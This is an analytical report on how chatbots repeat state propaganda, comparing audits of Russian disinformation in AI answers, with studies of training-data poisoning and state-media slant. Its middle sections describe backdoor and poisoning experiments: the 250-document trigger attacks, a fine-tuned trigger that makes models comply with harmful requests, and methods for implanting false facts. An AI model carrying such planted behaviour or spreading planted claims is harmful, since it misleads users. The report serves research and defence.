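| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 300 | Cited a source attributed to the Russian state | 18% |
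| Miller and colleagues at Demos, July 2026 | 3,000 | Endorsed the claims, repeated them uncritically or treated the source as legitimate | 16.6% |
| GDI, October 2026 | 128 per model | Repeated a claim, with or without a warning | Claude 70%, Mistral 71% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, November 2026 | 18,263 | Cited a source that a hostile state owns or influences | Russian 34.6%, English 9.8%, Latvian 4.0% |
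| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | Agreed with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

GDI's figures change most under a stricter definition, because its 70% includes answers that repeated a claim in order to cast doubt on it. For example, Claude's answer about Volnoye, which most readers would call good, attributed the claim of its capture to Russia's defence ministry and said that Claude could find no independent confirmation.

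GDI also published how many of the repetitions presented the claim as true, which was 28% for Claude and 48% for Mistral. These are shares of the answers that repeated a claim, so they have to be multiplied by the first figure to give a share of all answers:

- Claude: 0.70 × 0.28 ≈ 0.20, or about 20% of all its answers.
- Mistral: 0.71 × 0.48 ≈ 0.34, or about 34% of all its answers.

On this count, Mistral misled users far more often than Claude, although the two models repeated the claims at nearly the same rate (71% and 70%). GDI found that Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of its repetitions and Mistral in 20%, or about 42% and 14% of all their answers. In about another 8% of Claude's answers and 23% of Mistral's, the model repeated the claim without judging it either way. Claude was therefore about twice as likely to give the claim with a warning as to present it as fact.

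Even 20% is four times the 5% in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, although both figures count answers that affirmed the claim. Most of the gap is probably due to the choice of questions, because GDI asked only about data voids. The two studies also tested different models, about eighteen months apart.

NewsGuard's figure is harder to redo in this way. *LLMs grooming or data voids* says the figure mixes claims that chatbots repeated with claims they had flagged as disinformation. NewsGuard's published categories include a separate one for debunking, which held nearly half the answers. But an answer such as "Russian media report this, and I could not confirm it" fits neither repetition nor debunking very well. NewsGuard did not publish its coding scheme, so an outsider can't tell how it classified such answers.

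Demos would also classify some answers differently from the April 2025 test that produced the 5% figure. Among the answers in that test that cited Pravda sites without supporting the false claim, about a third presented those sites as one side of "conflicting reports". The test did not count these answers as support, but Demos counted it as a success for the propagandists if a model treated the Foundation's reporting as a legitimate part of a debate. Demos has the better case when the claim is that an army sells its dead as meat, since there is no real debate to report. But "reports conflict" may be the most accurate answer when the question is who controls a village this morning.

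Demos found that in another 30.9% of answers, the model discussed the topic without telling the user that the source was under sanctions. Adding these to the 16.6% would raise the headline failure rate to 47.5%, but some of them may contain nothing false, and a strict count of repeated claims would leave those out. The remaining 52% rejected or debunked the claim in some way.

One way to avoid these disputes is to grade answers on a scale instead of sorting them into two categories. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* describes a benchmark from the Institute of the Estonian Language that tests sixty models on fourteen propaganda narratives. Each answer gets a score from 1 to 5, where 1 means that the model repeats Russian talking points. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest, but the grader was also a Claude model. Disinformation experts validated its grading,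 which reduces but does not remove the concern that it favoured other Claude models.

It is easier to agree on whether an answer contains a link than on what the link means. A Kremlin web page, for example, is a reasonable source for what Vladimir Putin said in a speech. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that the answers in their study were generally factual even though many cited hostile-state sources. In *LLMs grooming or data voids*, only four of the 34 answers with Pravda links used them to support a false claim. The chatbots' main failing in the Latvian study was that they rarely told users that a source was tied to a state.

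Link counts can also miss false claims. Sadeghi reports that in NewsGuard's May 2025 audit, some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated Russian disinformation, linking to other Russian sources instead. GDI found that Claude searched the web in two ways and only one produced citations, so GDI's analysts had to read the answers to work out where the information came from.

The results depend just as much on which sources a study counts. Maristany de las Casas included official Russian channels, state-controlled media, and sites with hidden state ties, but left out pro-Russian influencers on X, whom Grok often quoted. FDD (2026), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, uses the broader term "state-aligned" for media that follow a government's agenda and lack editorial independence. AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign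 propaganda* (2026) reports that the think tank found such sources in 57% of answers on global conflicts. That is about three times ISD's 18%, but the figures don't contradict each other because the think tank was not looking only for Russian sources.

The same chatbot can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Greene and Shapiro found that Gemini did not cite Kremlin domains, that Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's perspective when presenting it, and that ChatGPT rarely agreed with Kremlin positions. In the April 2025 test, Gemini produced 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, but nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot. Copilot therefore cited the network in close to a third of its 104 answers, compared with an average of 8% across the four chatbots.

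Developers sometimes object that auditors tested the wrong product. OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that the model in the Demos study, GPT-4.1 Mini, had since been retired and was available only to developers, not in ChatGPT. Mistral similarly distinguished the raw model that Demos used from its finished assistant. These objections are fair for any claim about what ChatGPT's users saw. They matter less for businesses that built their own chatbots on those models and whose customers may never have known which model was answering.

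### The language of the question

The language of the question made more difference than any other factor reported in the Latvian study. Answers in Russian cited hostile-state sources 34.6% of the time, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian, so the Russian rate was more than eight times the Latvian one.

Maristany de las Casas, by contrast, found that language had little effect. Russian state sources appeared in 12 of 60 answers each in Spanish and Italian, and in 9 of 60 each in French and German. But the ISD study did not include Russian, and the sources that appeared for Spanish and Italian questions were mostly in English. The two results are compatible if the main difference is between Russian and other languages.

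Sadeghi cites testing by *The Times* of London and the Nordic Observatory for Digital Media and Information Disorder, which found chatbots particularly prone to citing Pravda articles in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. Sadeghi attributes this to a shortage of reliable content in those languages. But Latvian, which has fewer speakers than any of them except Gaelic, had the lowest rate in the NATO centre's study. This is probably because Latvian newspapers and broadcasters covered their own election thoroughly, so searches in Latvian could return plenty of good pages. On an obscure claim about a Ukrainian laboratory, the Latvian pages might have been no better than the Finnish ones.

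Russian has the reverse problem. There is a vast amount of Russian text, but much of it comes from state-coordinated media. Mandarin seems to have the same problem. NewsGuard found that leading chatbots spread pro-China false claims 33% of the time when asked in Mandarin and 24% in English. The research group Policy Genome ran a smaller test of Western, Russian and Chinese chatbots, with seven questions about Russian propaganda narratives, including whether the massacre at Bucha was staged. Euronews (2026) reports that the group also found that the language of the question affected how likely an answer was to contain disinformation.

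Some of these gaps may have nothing to do with propaganda. Greene and Shapiro also worked on a test of how well chatbots answered questions about voting rules in the 2026 US elections, and every major commercial model did much worse in Spanish. Chatbots can make such errors without foreign interference, so an audit that compares languages should also include ordinary factual questions, to measure how much accuracy a model loses even without propaganda.

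### Grooming or data voids

Sadeghi and Blachez think the Pravda network's false claims reach chatbots because the network published them online for that purpose. *LLMs grooming or data voids* argues that the low rates at which it found chatbots repeating the claims give little support to this theory, and that gaps in reliable coverage explain most of the cases where they do. It reasons that if flooding the web had worked, links to Pravda sites should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions, but they appeared only for narrow ones where a search engine had little else to offer.

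The researchers considered two other explanations. The chatbots could have made the claims up, but different chatbots were unlikely to invent the same falsehood, and the answers contained none of the fabricated web addresses that often accompany such inventions. The network could also have been targeting data voids on purpose. The researchers thought this unlikely because the Pravda sites copy pro-Kremlin material of every kind, whether or not Western media cover the subject. They argued that a network meant to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure topics.

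The first part of this argument is convincing, because the network's millions of articles did not produce a single Pravda link on the three claims that reputable media had widely debunked. The argument about targeting is weaker. Nobody can predict which obscure names people will type into a chatbot next month, so an operator who wants to fill data voids could sensibly copy everything and rely on search to turn up the articles that fill them. A contractor paid by volume would also copy everything, so the network's breadth is poor evidence for either side.

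More basically, propagandists can create a void in reliable coverage on purpose. In January 2025, Russian state media reported that a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih had killed a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen. No such instructor existed. According to Sadeghi, the name had previously been associated online only with an obscure nineteenth-century Danish American immigrant. Several chatbots then repeated the story as fact. Other reporters had no reason to write about an invented person, so nearly all the information about Hansen's supposed death came from Russian sources. Denmark's military denied the story, but only after NewsGuard asked about it.

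Propagandists can also exploit news events. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, links the video to Russia and reports that AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its falsehoods. People had searched for Talarico's name for months, but there was probably little reliable reporting on the newly invented accusation. The video was probably meant for Texan voters, in which case it was not a planted claim in the strict sense.

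GDI writes that adversaries can "create and exploit" such blind spots, and *LLMs grooming or data voids* acknowledges that some voids may be artificial. An article in Riddle, a publication about Russia, concludes that the data-void findings do not contradict NewsGuard's general picture, because propaganda does best on obscure topics until somebody rebuts it. That seems right, since "data void" describes the conditions under which a false claim gets through and "grooming" describes the publisher's aim, so both can apply to the same answer. The low rates do, however, refute the idea that volume alone can change what chatbots say about well-covered events.

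Miller makes a stronger case for deliberate manipulation of retrieval than anyone has made for the Pravda network. The models in the Demos study cited the Foundation's material through 437 different links, spread over sites that reinforced one another. This made one source look like many, so a chatbot that checked whether several pages agreed would find that they did. Miller also reports that 98% of the pages the team audited put no limit on how much text AI crawlers could take. This proves little, because a website that gives crawlers no instructions is open to them by default. The repetition across sites is better evidence of deceit, but it would also work on search engines and human readers, and propagandists used it before chatbots existed.

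Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues also tested the grooming theory by looking at timing. If a campaign had been trying to influence Latvian voters through chatbots, the answers should have cited more hostile-state sources as the election approached, but they did not. When the team asked about Sweden's 2026 election, 20.9% of the Russian-language answers cited hostile-state sources too. The researchers conclude that most of the difference between languages came from how the chatbots find sources, rather than from coordinated interference.

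These findings do not fit the data-void theory very well either. The hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, where the chatbot had many other sources to choose from. Most were overt Russian state media and institutions, and the Pravda network supplied only 1% of them. This is composition bias, since a question in Russian brings up pages in Russian, and the Russian state publishes many of the pages that rank well.

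Exposure that stays flat before an election could still come from a campaign that runs at the same intensity all year, as the Pravda network roughly does. The study also measured citations, so a few planted claims could have appeared in the answers without changing its totals. The Russian-language rate was almost fourteen points higher in Latvia than in Sweden. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the extra exposure to Latvia's Russian-language media environment, which reflects Moscow's long effort to influence Russian speakers abroad. Some of what the chatbots picked up may therefore result from a deliberate policy that was aimed at people and began long before chatbots existed.

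The Pravda network's tiny share of the links is consistent with ISD's study, where only two links led to it. But in Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025), an earlier and smaller Latvian test, Grok and Claude did list Pravda pages among their sources. The share of links may understate the network's influence if developers have begun to block its sites, as the change NewsGuard noticed in May 2025 might suggest. Which site a chatbot links to may also matter less than it seems, because a chatbot that stops citing the network's copy of a Russian state media article can often still cite the original.

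## Can a false claim be planted in a model's training data?

Researchers have planted false facts in the training data of small models and found that the models still favoured them after post-training. But those researchers controlled the data, and nobody has shown that a government has done the same to a commercial model from outside. An outsider needs a crawler to collect the planted page and the developer's filters to let it through. The model then has to learn the claim despite any true text it contradicts, and post-training has to leave the claim in place. Most attempts would probably fail at collection or filtering. On subjects that the press has covered well, true text would outweigh most of the false claims that got through.

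Most of the audit results above stem from web pages the chatbots retrieved, and a developer can block a website from a chatbot's searches. A false claim that got into the model's weights would be harder to deal with.

### What Common Crawl collected

In its April 2026 audit, *Pravda in the pipeline*, DFRLab searched Common Crawl for the output of known propaganda operations and then tested whether a large model had learned any of it. The entire archive held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab thinks the number rose because the archive's software had come to rate the site more highly. The site was adding pages much faster than Common Crawl was archiving them.

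Forty thousand pages is less than 0.002% of the 2.14 billion pages in a single monthly crawl, and the archive contains many such crawls. DFRLab nevertheless says the pages will "almost certainly skew" future answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, especially in languages with less training text. It also cites a study in which 250 documents were enough to compromise a model. The archive contains 160 times as many Pravda pages, but the study planted something very different from a false fact.

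### What Llama had memorised

Developers filter the archive and remove duplicates before training, so a collected page may not be used. To see what had got through, DFRLab ran memorisation tests on Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open-weight model from Meta that has had no post-training.

| Material | In Common Crawl | Result with Llama |
|---|---|---|
| English-language Pravda site | About 40,000 pages by November 2025 | Could not be tested properly |
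| RT article on biolabs, January 2023 | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Completed almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, a site of the Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 pages from 2023 | No trace found |
| Glassbridge articles | Pages without the article text | No trace found |
| Press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, 2023 | Archived with its text | Completed almost word for word |

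The audit could not establish whether any model had learned from the Pravda network, the operation most people worry about, because Llama's training text ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. DFRLab chose Llama because companies rarely release models that large without post-training, and acknowledges that it is about two generations old. DFRLab's statement that training data "has already been compromised" is therefore true of the archive but still a prediction about the Pravda network's effect on models.

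The best evidence that propaganda affected the model's weights is the article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, which promoted a false Kremlin story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. DFRLab argues that such an article can have an unusually large effect because little non-Russian reporting exists on the subject. But Llama might complete a well-known debunking of the same story just as readily, and the test does not show how a chatbot built on Llama would answer a question about the laboratories. There is also no sign that RT wrote the article for AI models, so any resulting slant would be composition bias.

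DFRLab attributes the near-perfect completion to the article's many archived copies. That may be right, but Meta removes duplicates before training, and repeated captures of one page are the easiest duplicates to detect. Llama may instead have been trained on copies that other websites published with small changes. Press releases also appear on many sites at once, which could explain why Llama memorized CGTN's advertisement for a documentary about the Iraq War. It also reproduced the phone numbers and web addresses of companies whose announcements had appeared on Glassbridge sites.

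Removing duplicates from training data should hurt the Pravda network more than most publishers, because nearly all its articles are copies. If a filter discards the copy and keeps the original from Russian state media, the network has added nothing. The network probably adds most in languages in which Russian state media publish little of their own.

The missing Doppelgänger pages are good evidence that getting into the archive is not enough. Meta's filters may have removed them, or the model may have learned something from them without memorising any sentences. Meta does not publish its training data, so DFRLab could not tell which had happened.

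### Links on Wikipedia

A false claim could also get into training data through a more respected website, such as Wikipedia. An earlier study by DFRLab and the Finnish company CheckFirst found 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Nearly four-fifths of the links were in the Russian (922) and Ukrainian (580) editions. The English edition had 133.

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) notes that developers often give Wikipedia extra weight in training and that it makes up 4.3% of the training data for OLMo, a fully open model. If a Wikipedia editor bases a sentence on a Pravda article, that sentence enters the training data as part of Wikipedia, and a filter that excludes Pravda sites does not remove it. Zhang and colleagues also cite an estimate that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of the Wikipedia text that developers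 use, which would be as much as 0.27% of OLMo's training data. The links that DFRLab found are far smaller in scale than this hypothetical attack.

The links are also weak evidence of false claims. On Russian Wikipedia, they mostly support biographies, timelines and accounts of regional politics. Ukrainian Wikipedia has used them in articles about Russian military losses, which the Kremlin probably would not want to publicise. Most links lead to crimea-news.com, the network's oldest site, and an editor might well cite it for local news without knowing who runs it. DFRLab thinks the timelines are part of an effort to shape the historical record, but it does not report who added the links.

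### The 250-document study

The study DFRLab cites, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), comes from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. The researchers planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. In this case, the behaviour was writing gibberish.

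The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models got more training text, as they normally do. Each model's text had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through it. One hundred were not enough, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger phrase and wrote normally without it.

Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which becomes impractical as datasets grow. In this study, the attack's success depended on the number of documents rather than their percentage of the text. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens (words and pieces of words) but only 0.00016% of the largest model's. The same pattern appeared in experiments that needed less computing power, in which a trigger made a model switch from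 English to German. It also appeared in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, where a trigger made models comply with harmful requests.

None of these behaviours involves making a false claim about the world. An invented trigger phrase appears only in the poisoned documents, so no amount of added clean text contradicts what the model learns from them. A false claim about a famous event is contradicted by other training text. Thousands of news reports contradict the false claim that Ukraine staged the Bucha massacre, for example, and a bigger dataset will contain more of them, so the number of false documents needed would probably grow with the dataset. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours require more documents.

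An obscure claim is an intermediate case. Almost nobody has written about Ostrelka, so there might be little to contradict a few hundred pages about its capture, and the 250-document result is a more reasonable guide here. That result still comes from models with at most 13 billion parameters. DFRLab calls them "very large", but the Llama model in its own audit is about thirty times that size.

### False facts in competition with true ones

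Zhang and colleagues had already tested an attack closer to what a propagandist would want. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which they had poisoned. Some of the poisoned text gave wrong answers to fifty factual comparisons, such as which of two rivers is longer. The rest favoured one product over another in fifty product comparisons. The attack used no trigger phrase, so it could affect anyone who asked the models about these comparisons.

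After post-training, the models still favoured the planted answers more often than unpoisoned models did. The largest one answered that Texas is slightly smaller than California. Post-training did remove a backdoor meant to make the models comply with harmful requests. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

The Texas experiment used 100 million tokens of poisoned text, about 240 times as much as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. If the researchers divided it evenly, each comparison got about a million tokens. The researchers found that a gibberish backdoor still worked when only 0.001% of the text was poisoned, but they did not test false facts at that level. The planted text also resembled the test questions more closely than ordinary news articles would.

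In a trillion-token dataset, 0.1% would be a billion tokens. If a Pravda page averages 500 tokens, the 40,000 archived pages contain about 20 million, spread over a great many stories. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that the pages have already changed models' answers about the war. They could still be harmful, because nobody knows whether the percentage or the number of documents matters more for false facts.

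A medical experiment suggests that much less text can be enough. Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, put false medical information into a popular training dataset and found that even a small amount produced models that could endanger patients. AMPLYFI's *Data poisoning* (2025), a company summary of the work, puts the amount at 0.001% of the training data, a hundredth of the share in the Texas experiment. Medicine may be an easier target than a major news event, because general web text contains little about many treatments. The result is more worrying for obscure political claims than for famous ones.

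To find out how much protection true text gives, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, continued the training of finished models on true and false versions of familiar facts. In a false version, for example, the capital of France was Marseille. They used Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters and varied the proportion of false text:

- When 10% of the texts were false, the models preferred the false answer in 5–9% of cases.
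- When half were false, they preferred it in 27–33%.
- When 90% or more were false, they preferred it in over 55%.

The paper's abstract gives the figure of over 55% for "moderate poisoning (50–100%)", but the models trained on equal amounts of true and false text fell far below it. True text therefore had more effect than its share suggests, at least for facts the models already knew. A propagandist who supplied a tenth of the text about a subject would have achieved little.

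The training text was unusually favourable to the false claims because it contained only the facts being tested. In a web crawl, these would be scattered among billions of other pages. Changes also carried over imperfectly into other languages, so planting a claim in Russian might have little effect on answers in Finnish.

The models' answers shifted more on familiar, concrete facts than on specialised ones. This is some evidence against the view that obscure subjects are the easiest targets, but the models had already learned the specialised facts. It may be easier to plant a false claim about a village the model has no information about than to change its answer about the atomic number of gold.

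### How firmly a false fact can take hold

A model might repeat a planted claim when asked directly but drop it as soon as the user objects. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Believe It or Not* with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. For each of 24 false claims, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on 40,000 machine-written documents that presented the claim as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

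The models held plausible false claims quite firmly. They applied the claims even in tasks that involved them only indirectly. For example, a model trained on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used the false temperature when writing software for a smart oven. The models mostly kept to the claims when the researchers warned them that their training had included something false, and when another model argued against the claims over several turns. They held claims that contradicted basic science less firmly. A model trained on a false law of gravity used it in physics problems but identified it as false when asked to critique a text containing it.

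The capture of a village is a plausible claim, like another that the researchers invented, that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022. If a claim about Ostrelka did get into a model's weights, a user who challenged it might therefore get a confident defence of it.

However, a propagandist could hardly match the researchers' conditions. They used about as many documents for a single fact as Common Crawl had pages from the entire English-language Pravda site. Those documents also made up half the text used to fine-tune the model after its ordinary training.

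Someone who controls a model's training can do more. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on documents about roughly 10,000 false facts, with each fact stated in a tag before the document. They then put false facts that the model had never seen into the tag. On simple questions, the model acted as if these facts were true, without mentioning the tag, 86% of the time, compared with 9% for the original model. When challenged, the fine-tuned model abandoned the false facts more easily than models trained on thousands of documents about a single fact. Both teams wanted better ways to test AI systems for safety, but their results also show that planting false claims is much easier for a developer than for an outsider.

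### A benchmark without web search

Unlike the audits above, the benchmark from the Institute of the Estonian Language gives models no access to the web, so their answers have to come from their weights. The Decoder reports that the benchmark has 75 questions in three languages, with neutral, biased and manipulative wordings. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first with a score of 95.2, followed by Claude Opus 4.7. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus came next, while models from the French company Mistral were in the bottom third.

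bb.lv's *Estonians Accuse Flagship European AI of Spreading Russian Propaganda* (2026), a reprint of a Euronews report, adds that all four Mistral models scored below 40% on recognising Kremlin narratives. At least twelve of their answers referred to sanctioned sources such as RT or Sputnik. Without web access, the models must have learned to associate those outlets with the subject or made up the references.

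NewsGuard thinks the Pravda network is probably responsible for Mistral's pro-Russian answers, according to the same report, but the benchmark does not test whether the network caused them. One of the benchmark's fourteen narratives is that NATO broke a promise not to expand eastward after German reunification. People have made that argument in books, speeches and newspapers for decades, so a model could easily have learned it without any Pravda pages in its training data.

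Developers all collect text from much the same public web, so the network's articles are available to Anthropic and Alibaba as well as to Mistral. The large gap between their models' scores is therefore more likely to come from differences in filtering and post-training, particularly since some of the questions are manipulative and post-training affects how readily a model goes along with a user. NewsGuard found that Mistral's chatbot Le Chat repeated false claims in 50% of English answers and 56.6% of French ones in April 2026, but these figures don't show whether the network is responsible either, because they cover claims about Iran and China as well as Russia.

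The Institute of the Estonian Language publishes the data from *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu*, its leaderboard that includes the benchmark, so outsiders can compare new models with old ones. To link a change in results to the Pravda network, they would also need questions about false claims that had appeared almost nowhere else.

### Is retraining the only remedy?

The experiments do not support a claim as strong as DFRLab's, that once harmful content is in a model's weights, "the only fix is a full (and extremely expensive) retrain".

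Further training can weaken planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues continued to train some of their models on clean text, and the trigger that switched them to German gradually became less reliable. The speed of this decline varied, and the researchers had too few cases to say why. Slocum and colleagues used fine-tuning alone to make a large finished model treat false claims as true. A developer could presumably use the same method to replace false claims with true ones, which would have the advantage of agreeing with the rest of what the model had learned.

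Poisoning may also not completely overwrite the original fact. Churina and colleagues copied the internal state of an unpoisoned model at one point in its processing into the poisoned one. In the best case, this restored the correct preference for 56.8% of the facts that had flipped. This is not a practical repair, because a developer with a clean copy of the model could just use that copy.

A developer may be able to correct a single known error without changing the model's weights. Anthropic dealt with Claude's outdated information about Trump's presidency by adding a reminder to the system prompt. Giving the chatbot a reliable page to read could also work.

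All of these remedies require the developer to know which claim is wrong, and nobody has a list of everything a model might have learned from 40,000 propaganda pages. Correcting thousands of claims could also damage the model. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on documents about one false fact became much worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones. The models kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, so a developer might not notice. More precise methods, which try to edit one stored fact directly, performed poorly in Slocum and colleagues' tests.

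DFRLab is closer to the truth if the goal is to remove every effect of a set of pages without knowing what those effects are. The only sure way to do that is to train a new model without the pages. But developers regularly train new models anyway, so in practice it matters more whether they filter the pages out next time. DFRLab recommends auditing public archives for such pages before training. It is most concerned about smaller companies and developers of open-weight models, because they are more likely to rely on public crawls and less likely to filter them rigorously.

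## How can state media slant a model without anyone aiming at it?

A developer could filter out every site in the Pravda network and still train a model whose answers favour some governments, because ordinary state news in the training data would be enough to cause this. A model that learns to predict such text will tend to reproduce its slant, even if the journalists who wrote it never meant to influence language models.

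The most thorough evidence for this comes from six studies, five of them about China, that Waight and colleagues published together in *Nature* in May 2026. The studies measured favourability, meaning whether one answer reflects better on a government than another, and did not count false claims, planted or otherwise.

The researchers acknowledge that none of the studies is decisive and that each result could have a more innocent explanation. They argue that state control of the media best explains all six.

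### State text in a Chinese dataset

The researchers began with CulturaX, a cleaned, deduplicated open dataset drawn from versions of Common Crawl. They compared its 189 million Chinese-language documents with two collections of state-coordinated media: about 530,000 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. Two documents matched if they shared enough five-word sequences to score at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 (none in common) to 1 (identical). Two assistants checked pairs just above that threshold by hand. One judged that 86% of them involved copying, and the other 95%.

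About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. That is nearly eighty times the number of Pravda pages in Common Crawl. Documents that mentioned football or the weather matched at about the same low rate, but for documents naming political leaders and institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the name. The rates for political names matter more than the overall rate, because a model asked about a party leader draws mainly on text about party leaders.

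In the researchers' most quoted comparison, the matched documents outnumber pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia by 41 to 1. This probably understates Wikipedia's presence, since other sites copy its articles and the cleaning may have kept a copy and dropped the original. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's text the same way they had searched for the state's, the ratio fell to about 12 to 1.

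Only 12% of the matched documents came from a known government or news site. The ten domains with the most matches include a biotech company, a machinery manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. The researchers think the most likely reason is that standard official wording has spread across the Chinese internet. A filter that blocked state outlets would therefore miss most of the matched documents.

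However, the result is weaker because most matched documents share only some passages with state media, and many are web pages that combine several unrelated items. A match could be a company notice with one stock phrase from a Party speech, or an essay that quotes the phrase to criticise it. A commercial developer might also have filtered out much of this text before training.

### What commercial models had memorised

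To find out whether it had, the researchers tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic for memorisation. They picked 1,000 phrases typical of state-coordinated media and about as many typical of other Chinese web text. A completion counted if it nearly matched the real ending. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state media phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases.

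One memorised phrase was a call to strengthen the "four consciousnesses" and the "four confidences", two standard Party formulas. Several of the ordinary phrases were disclaimers that a website did not endorse an article it had republished.

These results make it very unlikely that the developers had removed all such text. The researchers estimated that the state phrases were harder to predict than the ordinary ones, which is evidence against the models having guessed the endings because official language is formulaic. Since a model could also have picked up a slogan from somebody quoting it, the researchers tested three-sentence passages chosen at random from widely reprinted scripted articles. The models could reproduce some of those too.

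But a model can memorise a slogan without changing how it answers political questions.

### Adding state news to an open model

Testing for an effect on answers requires changing the training text while keeping everything else the same. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can do that with their models, so the researchers used Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model that Meta had trained on very little Chinese. They continued the pretraining of separate copies on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

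- news articles that the government had scripted;
- unscripted articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by topic, date and length;
- other documents from CulturaX.

Each copy then had the same English-language post-training. The researchers asked each one 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system, and GPT-4o judged whether its answers were more favourable to the government than those of a model without the extra Chinese text. A score of 50% would mean no difference. A copy trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time.

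The answers to one question, "Is China an autocracy?", show how large the change could be. Training used 64,000 documents for each trained model in this table, and the researchers translated the answers from Chinese.

| Extra training text | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | "China is an autocratic country", with power concentrated in the central government |
| Other web text from CulturaX | "China is an autocratic state", led by the Communist Party |
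| Unscripted state-controlled news | "China is not an autocratic country", but a socialist state with a "hybrid" system |
| Scripted news | "China is a democratic country", whose system reflects "people's democracy" |

Few political scientists outside China would accept the last answer, but whether it is false depends partly on how one defines democracy, so the question is useful for testing a model's slant but poor for testing its factual accuracy.

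All three sets of documents, including the general web text, made the answers more favourable overall, so some of the effect comes from training on Chinese text of any kind. The scripted articles had the strongest effect. The scripted and unscripted articles cover similar events and come from media under the same government's control, so the difference between their effects suggests that the government's own wording adds to the slant.

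The 80% figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, but not how much more favourable they became. A slightly warmer adjective counts the same as a change from "autocracy" to "democracy", and a single example can't show how common the large changes were.

The set-up also favoured a strong effect. Llama 2 had learned almost nothing in Chinese that could compete with the new articles, and it was trained on them last. Recent training text tends to influence a model more than earlier text. In their article for Good Authority, the researchers say this is a reason to interpret the result cautiously. They got a similar result with Llama 3.1, but they don't know how closely either experiment resembles the way companies train their models.

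### The same question in Chinese and English

The scripted articles affected Llama's answers most in Chinese. The effect carried over to Japanese and, more weakly, to Korean, whose script overlaps less with Chinese. If commercial models learned from the same kind of text, they should also give more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English.

The researchers tested this on GPT-3.5 in an experiment whose design they had registered in advance. They asked each question in both languages, then translated the answers into one language so that raters could not tell which was which. Nine research assistants chose the answer that reflected better on the country, leader or institution in question. For questions about China, they picked the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. For other questions they picked it 52.8% of the time, which is no better than chance.

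The comparison questions show that neither the translation nor a generally warmer tone in Chinese explains the difference in GPT-3.5's answers. The censorship built into Chinese models cannot explain it either, since GPT-3.5 is American.

In a larger test judged by language models, the gap was wider for the bigger models. Claude Sonnet's answer to the Chinese prompt was the more favourable one in 68.8% of comparisons, compared with 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. For OpenAI's models, the share was 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o.

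Several explanations remain that do not involve state media:

- People in China may sincerely write well of their own country.
- Post-training might have taught the models to give users what they seem to want, and a question in Chinese could suggest a user who thinks well of China.
- The English answers may have a slant of their own, because American and British news about China is often critical. An answer can be more favourable than the English one without being too favourable.

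The answers about Russia and North Korea help a little with the first of these. Several of the models were also more favourable to those two countries in Chinese, which friendly coverage in Chinese state media would explain and national pride would not. But the rates ranged from 53.5% to 77.8%, and the lowest are close to chance.

The researchers had written all these questions themselves, and some were blunt, such as whether a given leader is a dictator. So they repeated the test with questions from real people. They took 822 prompts that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of conversations that users shared in return for free access to ChatGPT. Another 130 came from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The answers were again more favourable in Chinese.

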